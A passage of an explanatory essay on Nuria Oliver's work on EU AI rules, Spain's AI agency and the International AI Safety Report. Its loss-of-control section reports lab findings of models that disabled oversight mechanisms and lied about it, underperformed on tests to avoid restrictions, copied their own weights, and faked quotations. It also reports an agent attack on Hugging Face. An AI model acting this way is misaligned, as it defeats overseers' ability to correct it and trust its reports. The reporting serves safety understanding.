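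Groups representing authors, musicians and publishers criticized the Code in July 2025, saying it failed to protect their work. Their objection is mostly to Peukert's chapter and the AI Office's template. The criticism that applies best to Oliver's chapter is that journalists, researchers and the people a model affects have no right to see the form. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding exactly how a model was trained, but a poor one for withholding the steps a company took against bias or the energy it used, since that information would help competitors little.

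### Regulation and European innovation

Oliver has consistently supported regulation. In 2023 she called for outside oversight but said that nobody could build AI governance in six months. In March 2025 she and the other chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. By September 2026 she was one of three experts who wanted developers to be legally liable for harm their models cause.

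The Act allows fines but does not give victims compensation, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability. A revised EU law on defective products, which covers software, is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone rejected for a job by a biased system.

Oliver responds indirectly to the charge that rules hold back European innovation. In an interview from around 2022, AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación asked her how Europe could catch up with the United States and China. She said the best way was to stop the brain drain and keep Europe's best researchers, and described the ELLIS programmes meant to do so. Her answer implies that Europe's main shortage is of researchers. This is plausible, though it also suits her role as vice-president of a research network, and it leaves open whether regulation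 adds to the problem.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues directly that well-designed regulation is the foundation of innovation, comparing AI with aviation and medicines. Other defenders of the Act rely on the same argument. The comparison shows that strict rules and a successful industry can coexist, but not that the Act's rules are well designed. The EU postponed some of them because the standards weren't ready.

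Other Spanish specialists want more regulation. Vilasoa Boo (2026), in *Expertos piden regular la IA por su impacto negativo en las mujeres*, quotes Alicia Troncoso, president of the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence, who calls the Act the beginning of a long road and wants clear responsibility when a deployed system makes mistakes. Idoia Salazar, who heads an observatory on the social impact of AI, thinks the Act is a good start but wants free official tools to help small companies comply. Oliver's form helps model makers comply, but most of them are not small companies.

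### The parliamentary visits and AESIA

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee has visited ELLIS Alicante twice. The first visit was in February 2023, nearly four months before Parliament settled its negotiating position on the Act. In its advance notice, ELLIS Alicante promised presentations on fairness, privacy, algorithms that users can understand, beauty filters and the automatic censorship of art on social media. These topics all concern present harms, so Oliver's focus on such harms predates the pause letter, which came out a month after the visit.

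Three members of the committee, including its chair, Ilhan Kyuchyuk, returned on 25 February 2025. Oliver introduced the foundation, and the group then discussed the Code of Practice and a "Security Report", probably the International AI Safety Report. ELLIS Alicante (2025) wrongly described both as documents that Parliament was preparing. Oliver was helping to write the Code, and its third draft came out two weeks later. The visits show that legislators wanted to hear from her, but neither the notice nor the later press release connects her advice to any particular clause of the Act.

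Oliver's seat on the board of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, brings her closer to enforcement. The Spanish decree that set up the agency in 2023 empowers it to carry out the inspections and impose the sanctions that EU law assigns to national authorities. Under the Act, these authorities can demand documents from the makers of high-risk systems and order them to fix a product or take it off the market. Much of that power will have little use until the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, though the Act's bans on certain practices already apply.

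In April 2026 AESIA also set up an advisory "ideas lab" of about thirty experts. Its first four topics are the image and dignity of women, disinformation, children's safety online and the future of work, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026). The topics are close to Oliver's concerns, but the ministry does not mention her, and her board seat does not show that she chose them.

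The form's middle column is for national authorities such as AESIA. If AESIA's inspectors wanted to know the size of the model behind a Spanish hiring tool, they would have to ask through Brussels, and under Oliver's form they would be entitled only to a range.

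## Her part in the International AI Safety Report

Oliver co-wrote the transparency chapter of the EU's Code and put her name to it. Her role in the International AI Safety Report is smaller. As Spain's nominee, she comments on drafts, but others decide the final text. Both full editions treat loss of control as a serious question and list her as a contributor. Given her limited role, this is little evidence that she has changed her mind since her 2023 articles.

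### Who writes the report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there backed a shared review of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 with over 100 contributors.

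Bengio appoints the writers, who are independent experts, mostly from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists check the early drafts. A full draft then goes to the panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. In 2026 the industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate.

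The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original rules, which give Bengio the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The panel meets at least twice for each report and tries to reach consensus, and where it can't, Bengio decides. A member who still disagrees with the near-final version can ask for a footnote or an appendix. These rules formally covered only the first report, but the UK government's overview page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024, updated July 2025), still includes the option of noting dissent. Governments have less power over the report than they do in the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

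### What Oliver's seat commits her to

The panel includes both scientists and officials. In 2025 its members included Canada's chief science adviser, a Sony executive and a member of the US Department of Commerce. Seats belong to governments, which can change their nominee or drop out. The United States had a nominee on the UK government's list in July 2025 but is not listed in the 2026 edition.

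Britain published the first list of members in February 2024, and ELLIS Alicante announced Oliver's appointment on the 19th. The 2025 edition lists her as Spain's nominee. The 2026 edition lists the countries without their nominees' names, but she is one of the 92 people on the author list of *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

That list shows that she took part but very little about what she believes, since someone can take part in a scientific review and still reject some of its conclusions. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. In the 2025 edition, the contributors make one joint statement, that they continue to disagree on questions "minor and major" but consider the report essential for improving collective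 understanding.

Bengio had signed the pause letter that Oliver attacked in El País. The report recommends no policies, so both can work on it without agreeing on whether labs should pause. Bernhard Schölkopf, who co-wrote the ELLIS article with Oliver in June 2023 and is vice-president of ELLIS Alicante's board, was a senior adviser to both editions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, contributed to both editions, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years that AI could escape human control.

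Britain also expects panel members to share and promote the findings at home. Germany's nominee, Antonio Krüger, used the 2026 edition to call for a German AI safety institute (DFKI, *2026 International AI Safety Report published*). Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, told Silicon Republic that he had served as a link to Irish experts (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025).

Oliver does not appear to have commented publicly on the report's findings. Rebeca de Miguel's announcement of her appointment, *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*, does not quote her. De Miguel, the foundation's head of operations, called the role "fully aligned" with the foundation's mission, giving fairness, transparency and privacy as examples of its work. Oliver's director's letters in ELLIS Alicante's *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual Report 2025* don't mention the panel.

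She may have discussed the findings elsewhere. ELLIS Alicante counts more than 130 media appearances in 2025, and her group probably discussed the report with members of the European Parliament that February. Her silence in print does not show whether she agrees with the findings.

### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

Both editions sort risks into three groups. The first is misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Sexual deepfakes and fraud with cloned voices are well documented, but nobody has reliable statistics on how common they are. The evidence on weapons is harder to judge. In experiments that Bengio describes in the 2025 edition, a model sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access did. Someone with such a plan would still be far from having a weapon, and much of the relevant research is classified.

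By the 2026 edition, several companies had added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, which is weaker evidence than showing that they would. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

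Malfunctions are unintended failures, such as invented facts, faulty code and bad medical or legal advice. In 2025 they also included bias, which put discrimination in the same part of the report as loss of control. These were the two sides of the 2023 dispute. Bengio reports that models frequently show bias by race, gender, age, disability and political opinion, and that efforts to reduce it can conflict with accuracy or privacy.

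Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI. Both editions include an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. This estimate is based on which tasks AI could perform or assist with, and is not a forecast of job losses. The 2026 edition has better evidence on what has happened so far. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

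The 2026 edition also has a new section on human autonomy. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and leads people to trust its output too readily. Oliver made autonomy one of her FATEN principles in July 2023.

### Loss of control

In the 2025 edition, the experts agreed that existing systems could not cause a serious loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought such a loss implausible, some likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition records much the same split. Sceptics argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others think even human extinction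 is plausible.

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and how much access people will give them. A customer service chatbot can do little damage whatever its tendencies, while an agent that can rent cloud computers has more opportunities to do damage.

Most of the evidence on abilities comes from laboratories. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

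These results are a reason for caution about safety tests, because a model that behaves differently when tested can pass and still be dangerous. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because researchers designed the settings to make rule-breaking possible and an instruction to succeed at all costs encourages it. In late 2025, agents also still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

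The evidence on tendencies starts with the simpler problem of training that teaches the wrong lesson. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, so when they moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, people had too little time to check a model's summaries properly, so the model learned to write more convincing summaries, with fake quotations, instead of more accurate ones.

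Neither failure threatens anyone's control over AI. The worry is that a much more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Some mathematical models support this, because an overseer who can interfere makes most goals harder to achieve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with a robot sent to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." But Bengio points out that some key models falsely assume a system is equally likely to learn any of the lessons consistent with its training. They also assume that an AI system has goals, which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose AI.

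The 2026 edition draws on research published before December 2025, so its account of what agents cannot do predates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That attack narrowed the gap between laboratory demonstrations and real incidents.

In June 2023 Oliver and her co-signers called an uncontrolled superintelligence a "remote possibility". Some experts whose opinions the report records would agree, so she could advise on the report without giving up that view. But the report challenges the idea that a remote risk can wait, because if the danger is real, the technical and political work to prevent it would have to begin while its likelihood was still unclear. The writers also accept that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

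What Bengio calls "passive" loss of control is much closer to Oliver's own concerns. In these scenarios, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque or too fast to check, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition makes this worse, since a company that insists on human review may fall behind one that doesn't. Oliver's principle of augmentation addresses a very similar problem. Both editions concentrate on active scenarios, in which machines resist human control. Researchers have studied these more than the passive ones.

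### Oliver's list of harms in the two editions

In El País, Oliver complained that the pause letter left out the harms AI was already causing. That complaint would hardly apply to the 2025 edition of the report, but it applies more to the 2026 edition. The table shows which harms from her two 2023 articles have their own section among the risks.

| Harm | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
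| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | No |
| Concentration of power | Partly, as market concentration | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Invented content and mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Job losses (joint article only) | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of transparency | No | No |
| Exploitation of annotators | No | No |

Oliver and the report sometimes use the same heading for different concerns. Oliver worried about algorithms that steer people's behaviour without their noticing, whereas the report's sections on manipulation deal mainly with people who use AI to spread persuasive content. She objected to the concentration of power in a few companies and their billionaire owners. The 2025 edition focuses more on the risk that hospitals and banks might all depend on the same few models, so that one fault could disrupt them all at once.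 Both editions discuss opacity as an obstacle to managing other risks, but neither gives it its own section among the risks.

The 2025 edition also supports some of her 2023 claims better than others. The evidence on bias was strong, and energy and water use was rising with no clear sign of slowing. Researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations linked to general-purpose AI. That finding addresses only part of Oliver's complaint, which included the collection of data without consent, a step that happens before a model leaks anything.

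Bengio writes in the foreword to the 2026 edition that, after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. His reason is that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what this leaves out, but does not mention market concentration. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the edition's topics, although the edition has no section on it.

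The team's reasoning is sensible, since governments need less help with harms that researchers have already documented well. Still, this is the kind of displacement Oliver warned about. Loss of control rose from about 10% of the pages on risks to about 15%, even though its section shrank from ten pages to eight, because other sections were dropped. The report kept its coverage of fraud, sexual deepfakes and the effects on young workers, all of which concern people alive now, so extinction did not take over.

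The narrower scope matters less if another body covers the rest. Bengio and colleagues say a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, considers the broader concerns. The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to Mila. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists Schölkopf as a member from Germany and Román Orús as the member from Spain. Oliver is not a member, although the harms she studies most now fall largely to this panel.
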